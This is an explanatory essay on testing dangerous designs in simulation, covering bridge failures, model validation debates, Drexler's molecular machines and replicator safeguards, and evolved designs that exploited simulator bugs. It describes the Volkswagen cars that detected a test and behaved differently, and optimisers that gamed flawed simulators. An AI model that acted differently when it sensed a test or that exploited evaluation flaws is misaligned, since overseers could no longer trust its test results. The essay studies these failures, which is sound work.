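# Testing powerful designs in simulation before using them in the world

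## The proposal to make mistakes in simulation instead of in the world

Simulation testing means trying a design in an artificial setting before, or instead of, trying it in the world. Computer simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and engineers now use it for aircraft, weapons, cars and software. Mostly it saves them time and money, since they could also learn by building the design and trying it. But a few designs, such as a self-replicating machine or a highly capable AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or moving a robot), might do so much harm the first time they failed that engineers could not rely on learning from failures in the world. The proposal is to let such designs fail in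 simulation and to release only those that have passed there.

### Where trial and error stops working

Engineers have mostly learned by building things, seeing some of them fail and changing later designs. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. That November, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted its deck until it fell into the water. The designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for twisting that could keep growing. Because of the collapse, designers of later long suspension bridges tested model decks in wind tunnels and built stiffer decks.

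Learning from failures works only while the damage stays contained and somebody still has the money and materials to build the next version. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, but a machine that copies itself would keep making more copies during the recall. Learning from failures also doesn't work when a failure is irreversible, even if each attempt looks fairly safe. If every new design carries a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that ends the whole enterprise, the chance of getting through fifty designs is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that nobody can use to improve the next design.

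K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed designing molecular machines in simulation before anyone could build them, quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that our theories can suffer in our stead. An animal that acts on a wrong guess may die, but a person can put the guess into words, test it and drop it. Virtual trial and error applies the same idea to designs, so a bridge can collapse in a simulation without hurting anyone.

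The parallel is weak in one respect, though. Popper's theories are tested against observation, while a design in a simulator is tested only against another theory, the one programmers built into the simulator. If that theory leaves out how wind can amplify a bridge's own motion, no simulated bridge will twist itself apart.

### A footbridge in a computer

A simulator is a program or artificial setting that stands in for part of the world and computes or stages what a design would do there. For example, an engineer can write a program that represents a footbridge, including the dimensions of its deck, the stiffness of its steel and a crowd of two hundred walkers, and computes how far the deck sways sideways as they cross. A sandbox, which people often confuse with a simulator, is a computing environment cut off from outside systems so that whatever runs in it cannot affect them. It is like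 a fence around a test yard where engineers load a real deck until it breaks. The fence protects passers-by but does not simulate anything. A simulated bridge needs no fence because it cannot fall on anyone, but software under test can delete real files or reach real machines, so it may need both a simulator and a sandbox.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the world in the respects that matter for a given question. TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, compares a mass on a spring with a detailed numerical model of a tower and notes that neither exactly represents the real structure. The simplifications an engineer can accept depend on the system and the question. For the footbridge, a mass on a spring may be enough to predict the rhythm of the sway but useless for finding the bolt that will crack.

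The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a design behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. If the program predicts a sway of 10 millimetres and the finished bridge moves 14, the gap is 4 millimetres. If the contract allows 20, this gap does no harm, because the result the engineer cared about ("under 20") holds in both places. When a result holds in both places, it transfers. If the program instead predicts 18 and the bridge moves 30, the simulated bridge passes but the real one fails the same requirement, and the pass is a false clearance. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether a pass is false, because a large gap is harmless when the sway is far below the limit, while even a tiny gap can put the bridge over when the predicted sway is close to it.

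Engineers need to check the simulator itself in two ways. The first is verification, which checks that the simulator solves its own equations or rules correctly. For a simple beam resting on two supports under an even load, a textbook formula gives the sag at the middle as 5wL⁴/(384EI), where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a number for the shape of the cross-section. The engineer runs the program on that beam and compares the result with the formula. Real bridges have no such formula, so the engineer also divides the computed deck into finer and finer pieces and checks whether, and how fast, the answer settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the most important indirect techniques for verification.

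Validation is checking the simulator's predictions against measurements of the real thing, for example, by sending two hundred people over the finished bridge and measuring its sway. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) say that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck, in large part because the inputs are uncertain. Calibration, which falls between verification and validation, means adjusting uncertain inputs until the output fits the measurements. It is useful but can mislead. If an engineer increases the stiffness of the steel in the program until the computed sway matches the sway measured with one crowd, that match doesn't show that the program can predict the sway with a different crowd.

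The checks are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that modellers often pick equations that are practical to compute, and sometimes pick them so that errors in the equations offset errors from dividing time and space into steps. Nobody can then establish separately that the equations are right and that the program solves them. Modellers can only tell whether the combination works on the cases somebody has tried.

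### Three sources of error

A simulation can give a wrong result because its laws are wrong. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. When a deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. A simulator in which people walk to a fixed beat leaves out this push, however finely it divides the steel. The engineers measured the effect with walkers on moving platforms and with crowds on the bridge itself. They then fitted dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

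A simulation can have the right laws but leave out situations that the design will meet. Our footbridge passes with two hundred simulated walkers, and then a marathon crosses the real one, or ice doubles the weight of the deck. The equations still hold, but nobody ran those cases. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, summarise what hydrologists found when they checked the forecasts of old groundwater models. Models that had reproduced past data well often predicted very poorly. In one review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually, either the modellers had misconceived the system, so the laws were wrong, or conditions had changed in ways they had not foreseen, so the situations were wrong.

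The remaining source of error is that a design may behave differently because it is in a simulator. This does not arise for bridges, because steel cannot respond to being tested, but a device with sensors and a program may be able to. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected the standard laboratory cycle, a staged drive on rollers, and switched the pollution controls fully on for its duration. On the road the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's physics was fine, but the result was misleading because the car behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Making the staged drive match a real commute exactly would not have fixed this if those signs remained.

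These sources of error have different remedies. Better measurement corrects the laws and a wider range of trials covers more situations, but neither helps with a design that responds to the test, unless it happens to remove the cue. The sources also combine. When a computer searches through thousands of designs for the lightest footbridge that passes, it will tend to find designs that pass because of a mistake in the program, since a mistake that makes thin steel look strong helps a design pass as much as strong steel would. An error that would hardly ever matter to a human designer then tends to determine which design the search selects.

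### Can a simulation stand in for an experiment?

Oreskes and colleagues argued that models in the earth sciences cannot be proven correct. Some of the models they discussed concerned a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the question was how water and rock would behave over very long times. They held that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. A groundwater model is an open system. Its inputs, such as the porosity of the rock, come from a limited number of measurements, and drilling enough holes to fill in the rest might change the rock. Averaging over grid cells loses any detail smaller than a cell, and even the data depend on assumptions about the instruments.

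They also argue that a match between a model's output and what is observed doesn't prove the model right, though a mismatch shows that something in it is faulty. Two different models can give the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel, often with no way to detect it. Arguing that "if the model is right the water will rise, the water rose, so the model is right" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They would let modellers speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of the matches. They see the main use of models as guiding further study and challenging what people already believe.

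Taken strictly, this objection to testing designs in simulation applies to all of science, since the same paper concludes that no scientific hypothesis of any kind can be verified. People still rely on bridges without that certainty. The hydrologist G. de Marsily and two colleagues wrote in 1992 that they did not want certainty and would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues called that commendably honest, and added that the public would react to it very differently from claims about "verified" models. The field never quite settled whether models can be validated. Rykiel (1996), writing on ecological models, cites some authors who call validation essential, some who call it impossible and some who hold that modellers can only ever invalidate a model. A footbridge is also a more closed system than an aquifer, because its steel is certified and the engineer can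 hang weights on the deck and measure the effect, although the crowds and weather it will face can't be fully known in advance.

Mary Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, located the difficulty with simulation in what it is made of. In economics, she argued, an experiment recreates a piece of the real world in the laboratory out of the same materials (people making decisions about money), while a model is an artificial world of mathematics. Inference from the laboratory to the world is therefore stronger than inference from a model. A model can surprise its maker, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of assumptions in advance, but the maker can always trace the surprise back to the assumptions. An experiment can also confound researchers by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain.

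Morgan's example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran and published in 1948. He gave students cards with the prices at which they could buy or sell, taken from an ordinary supply-and-demand model, and let them haggle. The average price was lower than the theory predicted and the volume of trade was higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. If his rules had forced the students to trade as the model prescribed, he would have got the equilibrium and learned nothing. Morgan calls such behaviour over-tamed, and she would ask of any experimental design, "Where is the potential for independent action in the experiment?"

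The footbridge illustrates Morgan's point. Simulated walkers programmed to step at a fixed beat may surprise the engineer by setting off a violent sway at one particular crowd size, but they will never change their gait as real people on a shaking platform do, because nobody programmed them to. Beisbart makes a related objection, that the person running a simulation controls too much of it for it to count as an experiment, and prefers to say that a simulation can model a possible experiment. Morgan's argument depends on the modeller knowing what went into the model, so it fits a short economic model better than a simulator that a machine-learning system has fitted to masses of data, where nobody knows everything that went in.

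Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, replied that the soundness of an inference from an experiment or a simulation depends on whether the thing studied resembles its target in the relevant respects, and that material is only sometimes one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of the solar system, where a simulation built on celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. A model made of the right material can also give the wrong answer. An exact one-twentieth copy of a steel footbridge, made of the same steel, would vibrate twenty times as fast as the original, so no walking pace could set it swaying. A computer simulation can get the original bridge's frequency right.

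Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, makes the same point with bacteria. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* evolving in flasks. In three of them the mutation rate rose a hundredfold within 10,000 generations, and the researchers inferred that something similar might happen in disease-causing bacteria outside the laboratory. In another study they noticed that the cells grew larger in sudden steps, and drew a lesson about bursts of change in the fossil record. Both studies use the same flasks but make inferences about very different things, so what is in the flasks cannot by itself determine how good either inference is. Parke concludes that nobody should rank research by whether it is labelled an "experiment" or a "simulation".

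She grants Morgan that when people know little about the target, a physical sample is often the better choice, which is why doctors try a new drug combination on mice and volunteers and not on a simulated body. The sample has properties that nobody has thought of, whereas a program has only those that someone put in or that follow from its rules. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, holds that simulation and experiment differ only in the background knowledge researchers use to argue that a result applies outside the study. Roush argues that experiment is superior when other things are equal, though not because of material similarity, and concedes that other things are seldom equal when scientists have to choose.

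Parker seems right about the logic, and the example of the steel copy is hard to answer. But to apply her standard, an engineer has to know which similarities are relevant, and for a design unlike anything built before, often nobody knows this. People most urgently want simulation for new designs that nobody dares to build, but the case for it is strongest for planets and beams, where the theory is old and has been checked thousands of times.

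### What a failure and a pass are worth

Suppose engineers test a hundred footbridge designs in the simulator, and ten of them would fail if built. The simulator rejects eight of those ten, but it also wrongly rejects nine of the ninety sound designs. Fewer than half of the seventeen rejected designs are bad, while only two of the eighty-three that passed are, so a pass on its own looks more trustworthy than a rejection.

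An engineer can follow up a simulated failure because the simulation shows which joint failed, under what load and when. Testing that joint in a press shows whether the fault is in the bridge or in the program, and the worst outcome of a mistake is that a sound design is thrown away. A pass gives the engineer nothing to follow up, so the two bad designs look exactly like the eighty-one good ones until somebody builds them.

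A pass also doesn't show how hard the test was. Suppose the simulator catches only two of the ten bad designs instead of eight. Eighty-nine designs now pass and eight of them are bad, which is 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the test. The test has become nearly worthless, but a pass looks the same as before. Parker borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and asks how unlikely a simulation result would have been if the hypothesis were false. For a pass, that means asking how often the simulator would have failed a bad design. She complains that much so-called model evaluation is little more than putting output and data side by side.

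People also tend to check a design less carefully once it has passed in simulation. For *What Does Simulation Want?* (2009), Sherry Turkle studied engineers and designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1980s on. Civil engineers there wanted to keep software out of structural analysis because they feared it would keep them from seeing sources of error. In 1984 a professor of architecture said that users of simulation must learn both "to do" and "to doubt". He expected them to learn to doubt with experience, but twenty years later Turkle found that experienced users had trouble with it too.

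The value of a pass in simulation depends on the catch rate, which researchers can measure only by comparing simulated verdicts with real ones, including real failures. Robotics researchers can count real failures because a robot arm that drops a cup does little harm. Nobody can do this for a design whose first real failure might be catastrophic enough to rule out further tests. Engineers then have to estimate the catch rate from similar but harmless designs, or by planting faults on purpose to see whether the simulator shows them.

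## Nanomachines simulated before anyone can build them

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed using simulation to test designs for machines that nobody could build then or can build now. These machines, called assemblers, would be smaller than a living cell and would make things by guiding reactive molecules into place. Some could copy themselves. If one of these escaped and could live off plants and soil, nobody could recall it, and Drexler wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". He wanted engineers to make most of their mistakes before anyone built the first assembler.

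### Designing ahead of the tools

Drexler's argument starts from a difference between science and engineering. Nobody can predict what scientists will discover, but an engineer who relies only on known laws can often work out what a machine would do long before anyone can build it. Drexler called this design-ahead. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the mathematics of reaching orbit by rocket in 1903, more than fifty years before anyone did it. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) put several chemists' objections to Drexler. Drexler replied that chemists and physicists are the best critics of such proposals, but tend to look at what they can study today rather than what someone could build in the future.

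The argument from atomic precision applies especially to nanomachines. Engineers break samples of steel bolts because even bolts from the same batch differ in their grain and hidden cracks. Carbon atoms of the same isotope are identical, so if a builder could put every atom where the design specifies, each copy of a gear would have the same structure as the gear in the computer. Babuška and Oden blamed much of the difficulty of validation on uncertain inputs, and atomic precision would remove many of them.

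Simulation is also easier for an engineer than for a biologist, who must take a natural molecule as it is, however hard its behaviour is to compute. The engineer can discard every candidate that is hard to compute and keep the stiff, simple ones with wide safety margins, so the simulator only has to be right about the molecules the engineer chooses.

Drexler expected software to make many of the design choices. A program would propose a design, test it in simulation, keep or drop it, and go on to the next. He cited a program that already worked this way to design warships for a game.

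### The fleet that won by the rulebook

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the program, EURISKO, around 1980. He used it to play a war game in which each player designed a space fleet on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under about two hundred pages of rules on costs, armour and weapons. He gave EURISKO the rules and a program that simulated a battle between two fleets. EURISKO ran overnight, designing fleets, testing them in simulated battles and learning from the results. In the morning Lenat discarded the weaker designs and guided the program. He estimated his own share of the credit at about 60 per cent.

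In 1981 Lenat entered the national tournament with a fleet so odd that the other players laughed at it. It won every round, although he had never played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a different odd fleet.

The result transferred because the same written rules decided the battles in Lenat's computer and the battles on the table. Once he had coded the rules correctly, there was no sim-to-real gap, and the only uncertainty was which fleets the opponents would bring. Even a design that exploited a loophole in the rules would still work, since the real tournament had the same loophole. But a molecular machine that works in simulation only because of a quirk in the simulator would fail when built, and automated search is good at finding such quirks.

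Atoms follow the known laws of quantum mechanics, but nobody can solve the equations exactly for more than a few particles. Every simulator of a molecular machine therefore uses approximations, and a design that works under them can fail when built.

### Two turns of a gear

The usual simplification is molecular dynamics, which computes how each atom in a small piece of matter moves. The program starts with each atom's position, velocity and mass, and a list of which atoms are bonded. It calculates the forces between atoms using a force field, a set of formulas that treat bonds roughly as springs. A bond with natural length r₀ and stiffness k, stretched to length r, stores the energy ½k(r − r₀)² and pulls its atoms together with the force k(r − r₀). Other formulas cover the bending and twisting of bonds and the attraction or repulsion between unbonded atoms. Chemists choose the constants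 to fit measurements of real molecules.

The program then divides the force on each atom by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, moves every atom as far as it would travel in one short time step, and calculates the forces again from the new positions. A hydrogen atom bonded to carbon vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and the steps must be much shorter than that, or the atoms overshoot and the simulated molecule flies apart. At one femtosecond per step, simulating one second of operation takes 10¹⁵ steps.

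Foresight Institute's *Differential gear simulated, Drexler joins Nanorex* describes the first molecular dynamics simulation of a gear that Drexler had designed with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Mark Sims, the founder of the software company Nanorex, ran the simulation with a standard force field called MM2. The gear went from rest to 60 billion turns a second in 65 picoseconds, simulated in 65,000 steps of one femtosecond each. If it sped up evenly, it turned about twice in that time. Sims stopped the simulation before the gear reached its full speed of 100 billion turns a second.

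Computers have become much faster since. In 2021 D. E. Shaw Research reported that its Anton 3, a machine built only for molecular dynamics, could simulate close to a million steps a second for a system of about 24,000 atoms. At that speed, simulating one second of operation would still take about 32 years. Freitas estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) that the simplest self-copying assembler would need at least 70 million atoms and perhaps 100 seconds to make a copy. Even if Anton 3 could simulate that many atoms as fast as it simulates 24,000, simulating one act of copying would take more than 3,000 years.

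Engineers can simulate one bearing atom by atom for a few nanoseconds, measure its friction and stiffness, and put those two numbers into a coarser model of the whole machine. Drexler never meant them to simulate a whole assembler atom by atom, just as nobody designs a bridge by tracking the atoms in its steel. This two-step method predicts average behaviour well but rare accidents badly. Suppose a weak spot on a part can slip into a different arrangement if it gathers one electronvolt of heat energy. By the standard estimate, the rate is about 10¹³ × e^(−E/k_BT) per second, where E is the energy needed, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this gives one slip every hour and three-quarters. A 65-picosecond simulation would almost certainly miss it, but a machine with thousands of such spots would have a slip within seconds.

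MM2's simplified rules also leave out some effects, no matter how long the simulation runs. The bonds are fixed at the start, so none can form or break. If two real gear teeth would weld together, or a strained surface would rearrange itself, the simulated gear keeps turning, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the design works. This is a serious limitation for simulating an assembler, which is meant to make and break bonds. MM2 also doesn't model electrons, so it can't represent an electric current.

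Simulation methods that include electrons are far slower than those that leave them out. A chemist with almost 25 years in the field writes in Somewhereville's *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* that attempts to bridge the two kinds of method have historically been too approximate or too slow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that William Goddard's group at the California Institute of Technology proposed in 1996 to simulate a simple assembler at work. A molecular hand would carry atoms from a store to a diamond surface, and the simulation would include the heat that each reaction released and the shaking that followed. By 2001 the group still had no funding for the project.

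### Would the parts hold still, and hold together?

The chemist Robert Silby told Garfinkel in 1990, "Molecules are not rigid." They vibrate and bend, so in his view they would not behave like the machine parts in Drexler's drawings. His colleague Rick Danheiser said that some structures Drexler had drawn for a mechanical computer could not exist, though he also thought the enthusiasts were helping chemistry by making it glamorous.

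Drexler answered the point about vibration with a calculation in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Heat makes a part held by a spring of stiffness k jitter around its resting place by a typical distance of √(k_BT/k). At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer jitters by 0.2 nanometres and would often put its atom in the wrong place. Silby was right that everything shakes, but whether the shaking ruins the machine depends on the stiffness.

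Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on soft materials, accepted this framework in 2005 but said it didn't go far enough. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on Soft Machines, he called a steady arm tip necessary but not obviously sufficient for a machine with many moving parts. He had noticed that Nanorex's simulations held the structures in place at fixed points, whereas in a real machine the mountings would wobble too.

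Jones also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. Modelling software assumes that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. But a tiny part is mostly surface, and decades of experiments have shown that clean surfaces seldom keep the structure that a simple model predicts. Some small clusters of diamond, for example, form an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. Jones accepted that a part might still last long enough to be useful, depending on how much energy is needed to start the change and how much the machine supplies.

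Friction produces some heat. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with molecular dynamics results, the estimates were much too low. That could be serious. By the formula above, if friction warmed the imaginary weak spot from 300 to 400 kelvin, it would slip two or three times a second instead of once every hour and three-quarters. Freitas cites a similar example from Drexler's book, a tiny force sensor that reads wrongly 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvin and 3 per cent at 500.

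Some of Jones's evidence came from Nanorex's simulations. He saw the wobble in them, and in at least one he saw the energy that should have driven the machine turning into random vibration. These failures were useful because an engineer could follow them up. Jones asked for simulations with shaking mountings and with force fields that let bonds break, quantum calculations for individual parts and, ideally, experiments. He wanted the same tests for Drexler's electric motor, which *Nanosystems* describes only in outline and which relies on electrons jumping across a gap of exactly the right width.

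Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, thought the idea of an assembler was mistaken. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need fingers to hold all the atoms around a reaction site, and that so many fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that an atom would stick to the finger that carried it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes join molecules without gripping every atom nearby, and an assembler would bring one reactive molecule up to another and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where most of the materials Drexler wanted could not be made. Drexler said that his machines would work in a vacuum and use no enzymes.

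In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a cold surface and to put one back, using only mechanical contact. This counts against the strictest reading of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, but it falls far short of an assembler, which would have to do this millions of times with different atoms and almost no mistakes. Simulating a turning gear in MM2 neither supports nor weakens the objection, because MM2 can't model atoms forming new bonds.

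Jones's criticism has held up better than Smalley's, partly because he claimed less. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he grants that rigid, diamond-like machines are at least theoretically feasible. Drexler's most compelling argument, according to *The future of nanotechnology*, is that living cells are full of molecular machines. But those machines are soft and rely on being shaken about, and Jones told Open Philanthropy (2014) that engineered ones were unlikely to beat organisms at the tasks organisms already do. Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* replies that people need better systems for making things before they can have better systems for doing things, but this is an argument about priorities and doesn't address the physics.

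Drexler announced the first full version of the Molecular Systems Engineering Platform, a free program he had helped to steer, in *MSEP*, a 2025 post in his newsletter, AI Prospects. Users assemble machines from atoms on the screen, with software borrowed from video games, and watch them run in molecular dynamics simulations. He still holds that densely bonded structures are extraordinarily stable and easy to model, but he says nobody can make the intricate ones yet. A user can click an atom into place, whereas a real builder would need a workable sequence of reactions to get it there, so a design can run perfectly in MSEP even if there is no way to build it.

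Drexler also warns that novices can easily build structures that "silently violate the conditions for model validity". The program has some basic checks and lets users add more. Quantum chemistry was still a planned extension at launch.

### The two-week revolution

If design-ahead worked perfectly, the results could arrive suddenly. Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist who helped create the programming language Smalltalk, called this the "two-week revolution". Engineers would spend years storing finished designs on their computers, and when the first assembler worked, it would build more assemblers and then everything they had designed.

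Drexler calculated that a molecular factory could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. If a machine with the mass of Freitas's smallest assembler copied itself at that rate, the copies would together weigh almost two kilograms after sixty doublings, which would take less than 17 hours. That would leave the rest of the fortnight for building the designs, provided that they worked.

Kaehler worried about bugs. A large program almost never runs correctly the first time, even though a computer follows its rules far more exactly than any molecule follows a force field. A stock of designs that nobody had built would contain mistakes too, and some designs would depend on others. With each mistake, engineers would have to go back to building, watching and correcting, a process that design-ahead was supposed to replace because it is slow, and that is also dangerous for a self-copying machine.

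### How often designed proteins work

Sims points out in *Molecular modeling CAD* that chemists and biologists have long used modelling programs to test ideas before they enter the laboratory. They then run the experiments, so for some molecules they can count how often the computer was right. The best counts are for proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most of the tasks in cells. A designer can specify a new protein on a computer, order the DNA for it and have the protein within weeks. Many designers want a binder, a protein that sticks to one chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus.

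The share of designs that work has risen quickly. Longxing Cao and colleagues published their method in *Nature* in 2022. They tested many thousands of designs for each target, and for most targets fewer than one in a hundred bound. Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2025 that between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs from their program BindCraft worked, depending on the target. Also in 2025, the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and about 16 per cent of the antibodies bound. The company reported a rate of 68 per cent for miniproteins, which are smaller and simpler than antibodies.

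All these designs had looked good on the computer, but about 84 per cent of Chai's antibodies failed to bind, which makes them false clearances. The failures were also clustered by target. If each antibody had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, all 20 designs for a target would fail only 3 per cent of the time (0.84²⁰), but this happened for half the targets. For those targets, the program's predictions seem to have been wrong about something the designs had in common, and running more of the same designs through the same program would not have revealed the error.

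These results are very good for a drug company. A failed antibody costs little and hurts nobody, so one success in twenty is enough, and Chai went from design to laboratory result in under two weeks. The same failure rate would be much more dangerous for a first self-copying machine, because one of the failures might be the kind of accident that Drexler said we must avoid.

Proteins are an imperfect guide to Drexler's machines. They are floppy chains that fold in water, and a stiff block of diamond should be easier to simulate. But the programs that design proteins were trained on about 200,000 structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory, and nobody has measured a working part of an assembler. Sticking to a target is also easier for a molecule than turning 100 billion times a second without wearing out. The protein figures therefore probably understate the prospects for simple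 stiff parts and overstate them for whole machines.

### A replicator loose in an ecosystem

So far the simulated machine has been alone in a clean vacuum. To predict what a replicator would do outdoors, the simulator would also have to include soil, weather, bacteria and whatever might eat or clog the machine. That environment is an open system in the sense used by Oreskes and colleagues, and a far less familiar one than an aquifer.

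Freitas's estimates vary greatly with what the model includes. He starts with a single replicator of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and lets its descendants grow as M = M₀e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ, the time for one round of copying, is 100 seconds. They would use up the carbon in all living things, about 10¹⁵ kilograms, in 7,600 seconds (just over two hours). But machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take more than three weeks to reach the whole planet from one place. The designs also contain far more sulphur than living tissue does, and waiting for sulphur could make each round of copying up to 41 times as long. Copying also gives off heat, and an outbreak slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect an outbreak in time to stop it.

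Small simulation errors matter more for machines that copy themselves than for a gear. If each machine leaves 0.95 working successors on average, the population dies out, and if it leaves 1.05, the population grows until something stops it. A simulator that underestimates this number by 0.1 can therefore pass a catastrophic design. The machines may also change as they copy themselves, so that they no longer match the design that passed.

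Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident. He still called for an immediate international moratorium on hardware experiments with self-copying, foraging machines. He exempted software simulations, which he called essential preparatory work.

### Sealed laboratories

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also proposed physical tests in sealed assembler laboratories. A researcher could build anything inside one, even something deliberately dangerous, but only information could leave. Each laboratory would be about the size of a thumb and contain a computer with molecular simulation software, so a user could try a design on the screen and then have a real assembler build it. The results could be used to correct the simulator, since real atoms weld, slip and rearrange even in ways the programmer hasn't allowed for.

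Containing nanomachines is easier than it sounds. *Unbounding the Future* (1991, hosted by the Foresight Institute), by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, points out that a few cubic microns make a roomy laboratory for such machines. A wall one centimetre thick would be to them what a wall kilometres thick is to a person, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate them. A researcher in Texas could remotely run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. Regulators would inspect the results, and factories unable to copy themselves would then make the approved products. The plan assumes that information is harmless without an assembler to act on it, which is harder to assume of a contained AI.

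Tests in a sealed laboratory can show that the simulator has the wrong laws, but not what a replicator would do in an environment the laboratory doesn't contain, such as a forest. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for the field, which grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, avoid this question by ruling out replicators that could function there. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, list the principles that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment and that developers should discourage mutation outside a sealed laboratory. A machine might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. If it carries its own blueprint, its makers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it.

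With safeguards like these, an engineer only has to show that the replicator stops without its vitamin, which they can test in a sealed laboratory, instead of predicting how it would fare among millions of species. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious" and noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA.

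The sixth version of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) states that manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. Small machines fixed in a factory could build larger ones, and a machine taken out of the line would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The guidelines are voluntary, though, and Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most of them. He doubts that a ban would work better, since even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the work to the few who ignored it.

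## Evolved robots and circuits that exploited errors in their simulators

Drexler wanted software to propose designs, test them in simulation and keep the best. Since the 1990s researchers have done this with designs that cannot hurt anyone, such as small robots and simulated animals. Most used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs and scores each one in the simulator. It then copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations. The algorithm keeps whatever scores well, including designs that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

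### Energy from nowhere

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of evolved designs that exploited errors in their simulators. One came from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated animals made of jointed blocks. When he tried to evolve swimmers, some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

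Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which calculates the forces at the start of each time step and treats them as constant until the next. This is nearly right for slow movements, but when a part changes direction quickly, the simulator applies the old force for too long, which can add energy. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the step length and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, the energy takes about 6,900 steps to double. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, it takes only about 70 steps. Sims's swimmers therefore gained energy from fast twitches that they didn't get from slow strokes.

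Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a strong upward force, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly along the ground.

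In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier, using a cable attached to two drums. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and gave a perfect score to software that would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

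William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an evolutionary algorithm and a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. They had checked the model on arrangements that a physicist would consider, but the algorithm also tried others. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants to search automatically for molecular machines.

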